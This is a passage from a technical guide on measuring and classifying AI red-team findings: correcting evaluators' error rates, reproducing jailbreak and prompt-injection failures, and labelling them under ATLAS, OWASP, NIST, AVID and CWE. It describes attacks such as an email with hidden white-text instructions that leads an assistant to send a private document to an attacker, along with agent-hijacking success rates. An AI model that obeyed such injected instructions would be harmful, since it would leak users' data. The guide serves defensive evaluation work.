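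t = (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.63 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 26%.

Out of 1,000 attacks, about 259 really succeeded. The evaluator caught 163 of them and wrongly added 37 failures, which makes 200.

The same evaluator would overstate a low rate. It would report about 6% for a model with a true rate of 2%, and about 40% for one with a true rate of 60%. Its errors cancel out when the true rate is about 12%. Uncorrected rates therefore make safe and unsafe models look more alike than they are.

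*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by precision, the share of reported successes that are real. In the example, precision is 163 ÷ 200, or 81.5%, and the corrected rate is 16%. This removes the 37 false successes but doesn't add the 96 real ones the evaluator missed, so it moves the estimate further from the truth.

The measured sensitivity and specificity are uncertain too. With n scanned responses, m₀ hand-labelled failures and m₁ hand-labelled successes, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of t as

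[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ (r + s − 1)²,

where r is sensitivity and s is specificity. For 1,000 scanned responses and 100 labels of each kind, their adjusted version for small samples gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 34%. An interval that assumed a perfect evaluator would run from about 18% to 23% and would not even include the corrected estimate.

Garak users may be able to start from existing error rates. The tool's *Detector Quality Metrics* page describes a file with measured rates for some of its evaluators, listing sensitivity as "hit recall" and specificity as "pass recall". Language models produced some of the labels used to calculate these rates. The "calibration" described in garak's *Calibration* page is the basis for the tool's relative grades and does not correct for evaluator errors.

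### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. At exactly 1, the evaluator's measured success rate is the same whatever the true rate is, and the formula divides by zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking and reporting J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) before trusting a corrected rate.

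J can also vary between target models. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology exam questions, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. In one of Fiedler's tests, correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates for only one of them led to a confident conclusion that the weaker model was better. These were exam answers, but the mathematics is not specific to exams.

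If the reported rate is below the evaluator's false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative estimate. Had the scan in the example reported 3%, the estimate would be about −3%. Lee and colleagues set negative estimates to zero. A reported rate far below the false-positive rate suggests that the evaluator produced false positives less often in this scan than in the labelled sample, in which case the measured specificity does not apply.

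A reported rate of zero may be only weak evidence that the true rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an evaluator that reported no failures in a batch of conversations with agents that handle transactions. The paper concludes that such a result cannot put an upper bound on the true failure rate without independent human labels. It estimated the evaluator's sensitivity at about 20% across kinds of failure, but correcting the reported rate required the sensitivity for individual turns in a conversation. Similarly, scanner users cannot use error rates for single responses to correct a success rate for whole conversations or garak's hit@k.

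### Comparing models and attacks

An evaluator can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each system. The evaluator is 80% accurate on both, but it reports an attack success rate of 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on A, and 90% and 70% on B. Correcting each system with its own error rates gives 50% for both. Correcting B with A's error rates gives 73%, which is worse than no correction. J is 0.6 on both systems, so a matching J does not justify sharing a correction, and sensitivity and specificity must each match.

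Sometimes two success rates do not measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which one attack scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first attack's score came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival had one response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

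The evaluator may also be right that the model complied, but the request itself may have been harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a benchmark of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the benchmark's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a high success rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if safe models have the same rate. For example, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models does not help distinguish them. An evaluator with many false positives can cause this, so it is worth running the same probe and evaluator on a model known to resist the attack.

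### A procedure for checking a scan

Suppose the evaluator for the online shop in the earlier scan plan counted 400 of 2,000 jailbreak responses (20%) as successes. Before reading any responses, the team should write down what counts as a success and decide how to label likely borderline cases, such as a model that is asked how to steal card data and instead explains how to protect it. In Bin Safi's study, rulings and reconciliation after the initial labeling raised one evaluator's share of non-refusals from 42% to 59% on the same responses.

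The team then draws random samples from both groups, say 100 of the 400 reported successes and 200 of the 1,600 reported failures. Two people label them independently, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, and discuss any differences. Suppose they find 82 real successes in the first sample and 24 in the other. The estimated success rate is

0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.12 ≈ 26%.

Because the team labelled only a sample, the estimate ranges from about 22% to 30%. The labels come from this scan, so the team does not have to assume that error rates from another model apply.

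To calculate the evaluator's sensitivity, the team has to scale the samples up to the full groups. That gives 328 real successes among the 400 reported ones and 192 among the rest, so sensitivity is 328 ÷ 520, or 63%. Pooling the 300 labels would give 82 ÷ 106, or 77%, because the sample overrepresents reported successes.

The team should repeat this calculation for each attack category, since an evaluator that works for one may fail for another. If the 300 labels are split equally among four jailbreak probes, each probe gets 75. That is enough to identify an evaluator that is wrong most of the time, but too few to distinguish 85% accuracy from 90%.

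If an evaluator does badly, the team can run a different one on the stored responses without repeating the attacks. The team should set aside some hand labels to test its final choice, because the evaluator that scores best on one set of labels may have done so partly by chance. If no evaluator does well, the definition of success probably needs revising.

The report should name each evaluator and its version, include its instructions and give the number of responses people labelled. For the jailbreak probes, the shop would report the evaluator's success rate of 20% and an estimated rate of 26% after hand-checking 300 responses, with a range of 22% to 30%. A team with no time to label responses can at least report the rates from two different evaluators, though the true rate may not lie between them.

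## Reproducing a failure

A person can confirm that an attack worked once by reading the model's response. Somebody usually has to reproduce the attack before a developer spends time on a fix, and this is harder with a model than with a software package.

A software flaw is reproducible if someone else gets the same result using the same version, configuration and steps. A file that exploits CVE-2025-32434 should run its commands every time PyTorch 2.5.1 loads it with `weights_only=True`. One careful attempt is therefore strong evidence for or against a reported flaw, so Berger could test the invented SQLite advisories by running their attack code. Exceptions include bugs that occur only when two operations overlap at the wrong moment.

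A model failure is reproducible if repeated attempts under the recorded conditions produce it at a rate consistent with the reported one. A prompt that works 12% of the time will usually fail on the first try, so a developer who tries it once and sees a refusal has learned very little.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

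P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only two tokens are likely, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer, and the refusal token scores 2 points higher. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model starts the harmful answer 12% of the time; at 0.5, it does so about 2% of the time. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so in theory the model always refuses.

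In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often sampling changes a refusal. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request 20 times per model, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the starting value for the random number generator, and reusing it repeats its random choices. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5.1% across the five runs at a temperature of 0 and 23.6% at a temperature of 1.

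Temperature can also change an attack's average success rate. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the success rate of one jailbreak method rose from 2% at a temperature of 0 to 20% at a temperature of 1. Other attacks in the same tests responded differently, so there is no general way to convert a rate measured at one temperature into a rate at another.

A language model used as an evaluator adds its own randomness. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) reports that the measured success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a jailbreak had to pass ten evaluations instead of one. The drop disappeared at an evaluator temperature of zero, so it came from the evaluator, not the target model.

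### Variation at temperature zero

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can get slightly different token scores at different times. If the two best tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

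Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

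The company then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the new routines.

Later work found the same effect elsewhere, though its size depends heavily on the set-up. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared answers to school mathematics problems generated alone and in batches of 32, and found that 53.8% differed somewhere. With another small model, batches of 8 changed the numbers at about half the steps for texts of 384 tokens, but at none for texts of 512 tokens. A tester who tried only the longer texts would have concluded that the model was deterministic. *Understanding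 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also matter. In reasoning models, an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

An answer can be worded differently without changing the safety outcome. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) changed the batch conditions for three small models and manually reviewed 63 apparent changes in behaviour. Only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16% over the full set. Across 15 models, the automatically measured rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. Batching therefore causes little variation in refusals for most models, but it can matter when a model only just refuses a request.

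A fixed seed does not remove this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls the random choice of tokens, while removing numerical differences between batches requires batch-invariant software.

### When the target changes

A developer normally decides when to adopt a new version of a software package. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with hosted models, whose providers can change the weights, safety policies or servers while customers keep using the same address.

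*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose such changes. DeepSeek's model name `deepseek-chat` referred to ten documented releases in succession over nineteen months. All nine developers offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented how to request a fixed snapshot, and only two publicly listed which snapshot each general name currently pointed to. None of the developers gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they were using was the one described in its safety evaluation.

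A fixed snapshot may still behave differently if the provider changes the system prompt or a filter. In 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving modified system prompts. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

Reproducing a failure also depends on how the model is accessed. By default, Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI models with a content filter that OpenAI's own interface does not apply. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which hosts the same weights, does not. Of the companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied, Replicate came closest to the way software packages are versioned. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, and users can still query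 old versions.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect changes in hosted models. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and compare the probabilities of the most likely tokens with those from earlier requests. They checked 189 models every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes affecting 29 of them. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it would probably miss a separate filter that only screens finished text. It also needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the models reachable through the gateway OpenRouter returned.

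Agents add another source of variation, because they act on web pages and tool results that can change between runs. In tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, GPT-5 solved some security exercises by finding published solutions online. The result could have been different if the page had moved or the search had returned something else. A prompt injection hidden in a web page can also fail to reach the agent on a later run for these reasons. A tester can save the page and every tool result, then supply the saved copies on later attempts.

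### How many attempts a claim needs

If an attack has a chance p of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A failure that occurs in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 150. A tester who makes only 10 attempts will therefore miss it about four times out of five. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so each one should start a new conversation with any stored memory cleared to keep earlier attempts from affecting it.

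A run with no failures is still consistent with a range of failure rates. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So 100 clean attempts rule out rates above about 3% at the 95% level, but not lower ones. In general, n clean attempts give an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean attempts.

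The textbook confidence interval breaks down here. It is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n],

and for no failures in 100 attempts it gives 0 ± 0, as if the tester had proved the failure impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 0% to 3.7% for the same result. (It is slightly wider than the 3% limit because it allows for error in both directions.)

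Comparing two rates takes more attempts than people often expect. Suppose an attack succeeds 12 times in 100 against one model and 20 times in 100 against another. The difference is 8 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

8 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) × 100 ≈ 8 ± 10.

The interval runs from about −2 to 18 points. It includes zero, so these results do not show that the models differ. If the true rates were 12% and 20%, the tester would need about 330 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

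Another mistake is to estimate the rate from the attempt that uncovered the failure. Suppose a scan sends 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 2% chance of working. About 20 will succeed. If the tester then retries those 20 once each, there is a two-thirds chance that none will work again, and the tester may wrongly dismiss them all as flukes. The tester should estimate the rate from new attempts made after choosing the prompt.

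### What repeated attempts reveal

An attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested hidden instructions against an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful script or emailing out a login code, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each one 25 times.

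If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The success rate rose to only 80%, which implies that some attacks worked nearly always and others almost never. A tester therefore has to estimate the rate for each attack separately, because the formula cannot predict the result of repeated attempts from an average rate.

Repetition can also expose failures without any jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2 7B, an older model. With one response per request, none of their three evaluators counted any successes. With 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, a keyword search for refusals counted at least one success for every request, and a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria did so for half of them.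 Some of these successes may be evaluator mistakes, because the responses included incoherent and unrelated text.

Temperature affects the chance of getting at least one success in many attempts more than it affects the average success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under many sampling settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which can produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

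Larsen recommends one response per request at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. Those numbers are meant to identify the label that a model gives most often. They are much too small for finding rare failures, since three attempts have only a 6% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 2% of responses.

### Why prompts also need to vary

Running one prompt a thousand times gives a precise failure rate for that prompt but almost no information about a different one. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses received the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

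For an average over many prompts, a standard formula shows how much information the repeats add:

effective number of attempts = total attempts ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

Here m is the number of attempts per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same prompt. ρ is 0 if all prompts are equally likely to work and 1 if each prompt either always works or never does. The plan for the online shop had 3,000 attempts, five for each of 600 emails with hidden instructions. If ρ is 0.5, these are equivalent to 1,000 independent attempts. Ten emails with 300 attempts each would also take 3,000 queries but would be equivalent to only about 20 independent attempts.

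A margin of error that treats related questions as independent will be too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors could more than triple when related questions were grouped in the calculation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend explicit statistical models for benchmark results. Generalised linear mixed models, for example, can estimate the variation between prompts separately from the variation between attempts.

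Rewording one prompt 600 times does not fully solve the problem, because the versions may all succeed or fail together. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks that take all their questions from 2 to 10 sources: with so few sources, even the usual corrections understate the uncertainty. If the shop's 600 emails came from four templates, the team should write more templates before it runs more attempts.

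### Exact replay, similar rates and new inputs

People use "reproduced" for several different results, and a report should specify which one it means.

An exact replay reproduces the same output from the same input, token for token. It requires the same weights, software, hardware and seed, along with batch-invariant routines and saved tool results. A team that runs its own model can arrange all this, but a customer of a hosted model usually cannot. Exact replay helps a developer trace how one response came about, but it does not show how often the failure occurs.

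For most reports, the more useful test is whether a second tester gets the same failure at a similar rate. Suppose the shop reports that a hidden instruction worked in 12 of 100 attempts. If the provider gets 20 in 100, the results are consistent. Zero successes in 20 attempts wouldn't contradict the report, because that would happen about 8% of the time at a true rate of 12%. Zero successes in 100 attempts would almost never happen at that rate, so the two teams should then check whether they tested the same snapshot with the same settings and filters.

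Finding the same weakness with new inputs is stronger evidence that the problem is general. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of an agent's office tasks, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging applications, which they were not designed for.

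Outside testers may need permission to try to reproduce a failure. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking or include clauses about competing products that could cover it.

### What to record

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft NIST guide in 2026, says consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". The table lists what a second tester would need to reproduce the failure, using the shop's assistant as the example.

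| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The dated snapshot name, or the checksum and numerical precision of a downloaded file |
| Access route | The shop's application or the bare model, the hosting company and the address used |
| Settings | Temperature, other sampling settings, length limit and seed, plus the full system prompt and any filters |
| Full conversation | Every message in order, the email containing the attack, and all tool calls and results |
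| Evaluator | Name, version, instructions, temperature and success threshold |
| Number of attempts | Prompts, attempts per prompt, successes, failures and errors, and how the tester chose the prompts |
| Date | Start and end times, with the time zone |

If the team runs the model itself, the record should also give the type and number of graphics processors, the software version and the batch size. It should list each attempt as well as the totals. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), for example, counts variations of a prompt separately from responses to each variation, and nobody can recover those two numbers from a single success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to reanalyse other researchers' jailbreak results but had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

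A provider may also retire a hosted model before anyone can repeat the test. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Between those dates, a tester who used only Anthropic's interface could not reproduce a failure that might still have affected Bedrock's customers.

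## Classifying a finding

After reproducing a failure, a team has to describe it in terms that other people and tools recognise. The CVE record supplies most of that description for a flaw in a software package, but someone testing a model has to choose among several classification schemes, many of which mix up four different things.

The attack is what the attacker does, and the weakness is whatever in the system lets the attack work. The effect is what the system then does wrong, such as revealing data, and the harm is what people suffer as a result. In CVE-2025-32434, the attack is supplying a malicious model file, the weakness is unsafe loading (CWE-502), and the effect is that the attacker's commands run on the machine. The harm depends on the machine, since people may lose their privacy if it holds patient records, but probably nobody suffers if it is an empty test server.

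### Why the attack and the weakness need stable names

Scanners need stable attack names so people can compare results and remove duplicates. An attack that hides instructions in material a model reads is "latent injection" in garak, "agent hijacking" in CAISI's terminology, and "indirect prompt injection" in other schemes. A program that merges reports from several tools by attack name could count the same problem three times.

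The weakness needs a name because the weakness determines the repair. For example, a filter that checks only plain English text misses both translated prompts and prompts encoded in Base64. These are different attacks, but one repair might stop both. A single attack can also exploit two weaknesses. A hidden instruction in an email may work because the model follows instructions in text from strangers and because the application lets the model send files without approval. Fixing either weakness could stop the attack, so the team needs to know about both.

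Effects and harms depend more on where the model is used. Jailbreaking a model tested on its own has no victim, and a scan can't show which databases a customer will later connect to the model. The scanner can record the effect it detected, and the system's owner can then judge the possible harm.

### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE, which also runs the CVE list, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. At the top level, ATLAS lists tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage, such as gaining initial access. Each tactic contains techniques for reaching that goal, and some techniques have sub-techniques. Every technique has an ID. For example, LLM Prompt Injection is AML.T0051, and its indirect form is AML.T0051.001.

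MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. That version also added a maturity level for each technique: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" if attackers have used it. A team with a long list of findings can use these levels to help decide what to examine first.

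ATLAS has grown since then and now has monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a joint project with companies helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Some of those may already be in the September count, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

Other websites give conflicting totals for later versions. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 and reports that version 5.4.0 added more, but a reference page titled *MITRE ATLAS* gives 84 for version 5.4.0. A report should therefore take any total it cites from MITRE and name the version. By any of these counts, ATLAS is much smaller than ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques,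 according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

NIST's report AI 100-2, last updated in March 2025, is a taxonomy with definitions rather than a growing database. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main families for predictive systems, such as image classifiers, are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative systems, they are supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

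The boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injection has been disputed. The January 2024 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison called a misclassification. The 2025 edition uses the broader heading "direct prompting attacks", which covers both without making one a kind of the other. The classification affects statistics, since a count of "prompt injections" may or may not include cases where a user talked a chatbot out of a refusal.

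### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks ten risks for applications built on language models. It released the current edition of the list in August 2026. The table uses the names and numbers from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The last column is an interpretation and not part of OWASP's list.

| 2026 number | Risk | 2025 number | What the name mainly describes |
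|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | LLM01 | Attack |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | Effect |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | LLM06 | Weakness |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | LLM03 | Route of attack |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | Attack |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | Weakness |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 | Effect |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07 (as System Prompt Leakage) | Effect |
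| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | Weakness |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | Weakness |

The numbers are ranks, so they are not stable identifiers. Eight of the ten changed meaning between the two editions. In a scan report, "LLM06" without a year could mean excessive agency (2025) or unbounded consumption (2026), so any tool that tags its tests with these numbers needs to include the year.

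The mixture of attacks, weaknesses and effects also complicates the evidence behind the ranking. For the 2026 edition, OWASP gave a vote by practitioners three-quarters of the weight and based the rest on data from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

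That may be right, but overlap between the entries could also produce this result. When an injected instruction causes a leak, the public record may describe only the leak, and whoever classifies the incident would then label it information disclosure. The incident count alone cannot separate the effect of good defences from the effect of this labelling.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers systems in which the model acts through tools and keeps a memory between sessions. Its entries run from ASI01 to ASI10, starting with Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02). Many assistants need both lists because they answer questions like a chatbot and also send messages or change files.

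### AVID and records of harm

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open collection of AI failures with its own taxonomy. It classifies each failure by its effect and by the stage of development at which the risk arises. Effects fall into three domains: security, ethics and performance. The six stages run from understanding the business problem to deployment.

AVID covers failures that need no attacker. In one report, a model gave a neutral sentence about where a film was made different sentiment ratings depending on the country named. AVID files this failure under ethics, as a problem of group fairness in deployment.

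Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted only 40 vulnerabilities on the AVID site, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports, 2 of them from 2025. CVE gains more records than that in a typical hour or two of late 2026, so AVID is more useful as a vocabulary than as a database to match scans against.

The AI Incident Database is larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, and records harm that has happened or nearly happened. One scheme it uses, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, counts an event as AI harm only if there was a harmful event, somebody was harmed, an AI system was involved, and the system's behaviour was directly linked to the harm. A scanner's finding from a test environment normally does not meet this definition, because nobody was harmed.

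### CWE's entries for AI

CWE is the scheme most concerned with the weakness itself, and package scanners already use it. Version 4.20, released in April 2026, added a view that collects entries relevant to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses in CWE at that time. Thirteen are ordinary software weaknesses, such as missing authorization and CWE-502, and four are specific to AI:

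| Entry | What the product does wrong |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | It uses a model to recognise images, sounds or similar inputs, but does not handle inputs altered to cause a wrong answer |
| CWE-1426 | It uses generative AI but does not properly check the output against its security, content or privacy policy |
| CWE-1427 | It builds prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from telling that data apart from the developer's instructions |
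| CWE-1434 | It runs a generative model with settings that cause an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected outputs |

All four CWE entries describe a product that contains a model. This suits CWE-1426, where the application's developer can add a check. It suits a jailbreak of a downloaded model less well, because there may be no surrounding product. None of the four describes a backdoor in the weights. Only the definition of CWE-1434 mentions a rate, and it doesn't specify an acceptable one.

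The line between AI weaknesses and ordinary ones is also unclear. MITRE lists CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 as specific to AI, but also includes them under *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*. Only CWE-1039 is in the AI-specific group but not the general one.

In a note on the view, MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI remain hard to tell apart from the weaknesses behind them, partly because much recent research has concentrated on the attacks. MITRE adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses common to most kinds of software.

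Prompt injection is hard to classify. CWE treats CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection, in which software builds a command from outside text without removing the parts that have special meaning. A programmer can usually prevent that by separating data from commands. A language model receives both as text, and CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which reproduces the CWE entry, explains that the model often can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. The weakness is therefore partly a general property of language models, so a developer can't remove it by correcting one line.

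The entry's guidance on use narrows it further by noting that a different CWE might be needed for jailbreaking, or for prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. The entry may therefore be wrong for either problem, even though it is the obvious one for a tester to look up.

CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, changed the format more than these definitions. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), an entry can now record "dimensions", the aspects of a weakness it focuses on, and mark two weaknesses as overlapping. It can also name stages of AI development, such as training, which CWE-1427 lists as a point where the weakness can arise. These additions help MITRE describe how AI entries overlap. In CWE-1427, the release updated only the examples, so the warning about indirect injection still applies.

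### One finding in every scheme

Suppose an email assistant can search a user's files and send replies. An attacker sends the user a message with instructions in white text on a white background. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the hidden text, finds a private document and emails its contents to the attacker.

The hidden instructions are the attack. There are at least two possible weaknesses: the assistant treats a stranger's text as a command, and it can send private files without asking the user. The effect is the disclosure of the document. The harm depends on the document's contents. Disclosing an employee's medical history, for example, would do more harm than disclosing a lunch menu.

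| Scheme | Attack | Weakness | Effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | No label | LLM Data Leakage | External Harms, which has subtypes such as financial harm |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection | No label | Privacy compromise, as the attacker's goal | No label |
| OWASP list for language models (2026) | Prompt Injection | Excessive Agency | Sensitive Information Disclosure | No label |
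| OWASP list for agents | Agent Goal Hijack | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | No separate label | No label |
| AVID | No close match | Over-permissive API | Information Leak | Several kinds of safety problem |
| CWE | No label | CWE-1427, CWE-250 or CWE-1426 | No label | No label |

ATLAS and NIST define the attack almost identically. MITRE's *Indirect* defines the sub-technique as injecting prompts through a separate data channel that the model reads, and notes that they may be hidden from the user. OWASP's Prompt Injection is broader, so that label alone does not record that the instructions came from an email rather than from the user. That detail matters to the team because a filter on the chat window would not scan the email.

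ATLAS is also more detailed because it can describe the incident as a sequence of techniques. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* covers prompts that make a model reveal information, including information from connected data sources. PromptRiskDB's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes planting a prompt where an AI system will later read it. This technique probably fits the delivery of the email, though whether an inbox counts as a public-facing application is debatable. ATLAS can therefore distinguish a scan that only delivers the email from one that also extracts the document.

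CWE distinguishes causes more finely. If the assistant had access to files it did not need for summaries, CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, fits well. MITRE's AI view gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for it. If the product should have checked outgoing messages for private data, CWE-1426 fits. If the problem is how the product combined the email with its own instructions, CWE-1427 is the natural choice, subject to the warning about indirect injection. A behavioural scanner records only inputs and outputs, so it can propose these entries, but somebody has to inspect how the application is built to choose between them.

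AVID's security categories include data poisoning, model theft and adversarial examples, but none for injected instructions. Its "exfiltration" category doesn't fit the leak, because its two subcategories are model theft and model inversion, which means recovering training data from a model. An information leak through an over-permissive API is a closer match, though the attacker received the private document by email, not by querying an interface.

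No label covers the model's learned tendency to obey hidden instructions. Two assistants built the same way could get identical labels even if one obeyed 1% of such instructions and the other 60%.

A finding's record could contain the ATLAS ID for the attack, one or more candidate CWE entries with the reason for each, and a plain description of the effect. It should also give the ATLAS and CWE versions used and keep the scanner's own name for the test, so that someone can relabel the finding later without repeating the scan.

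### Translating between schemes

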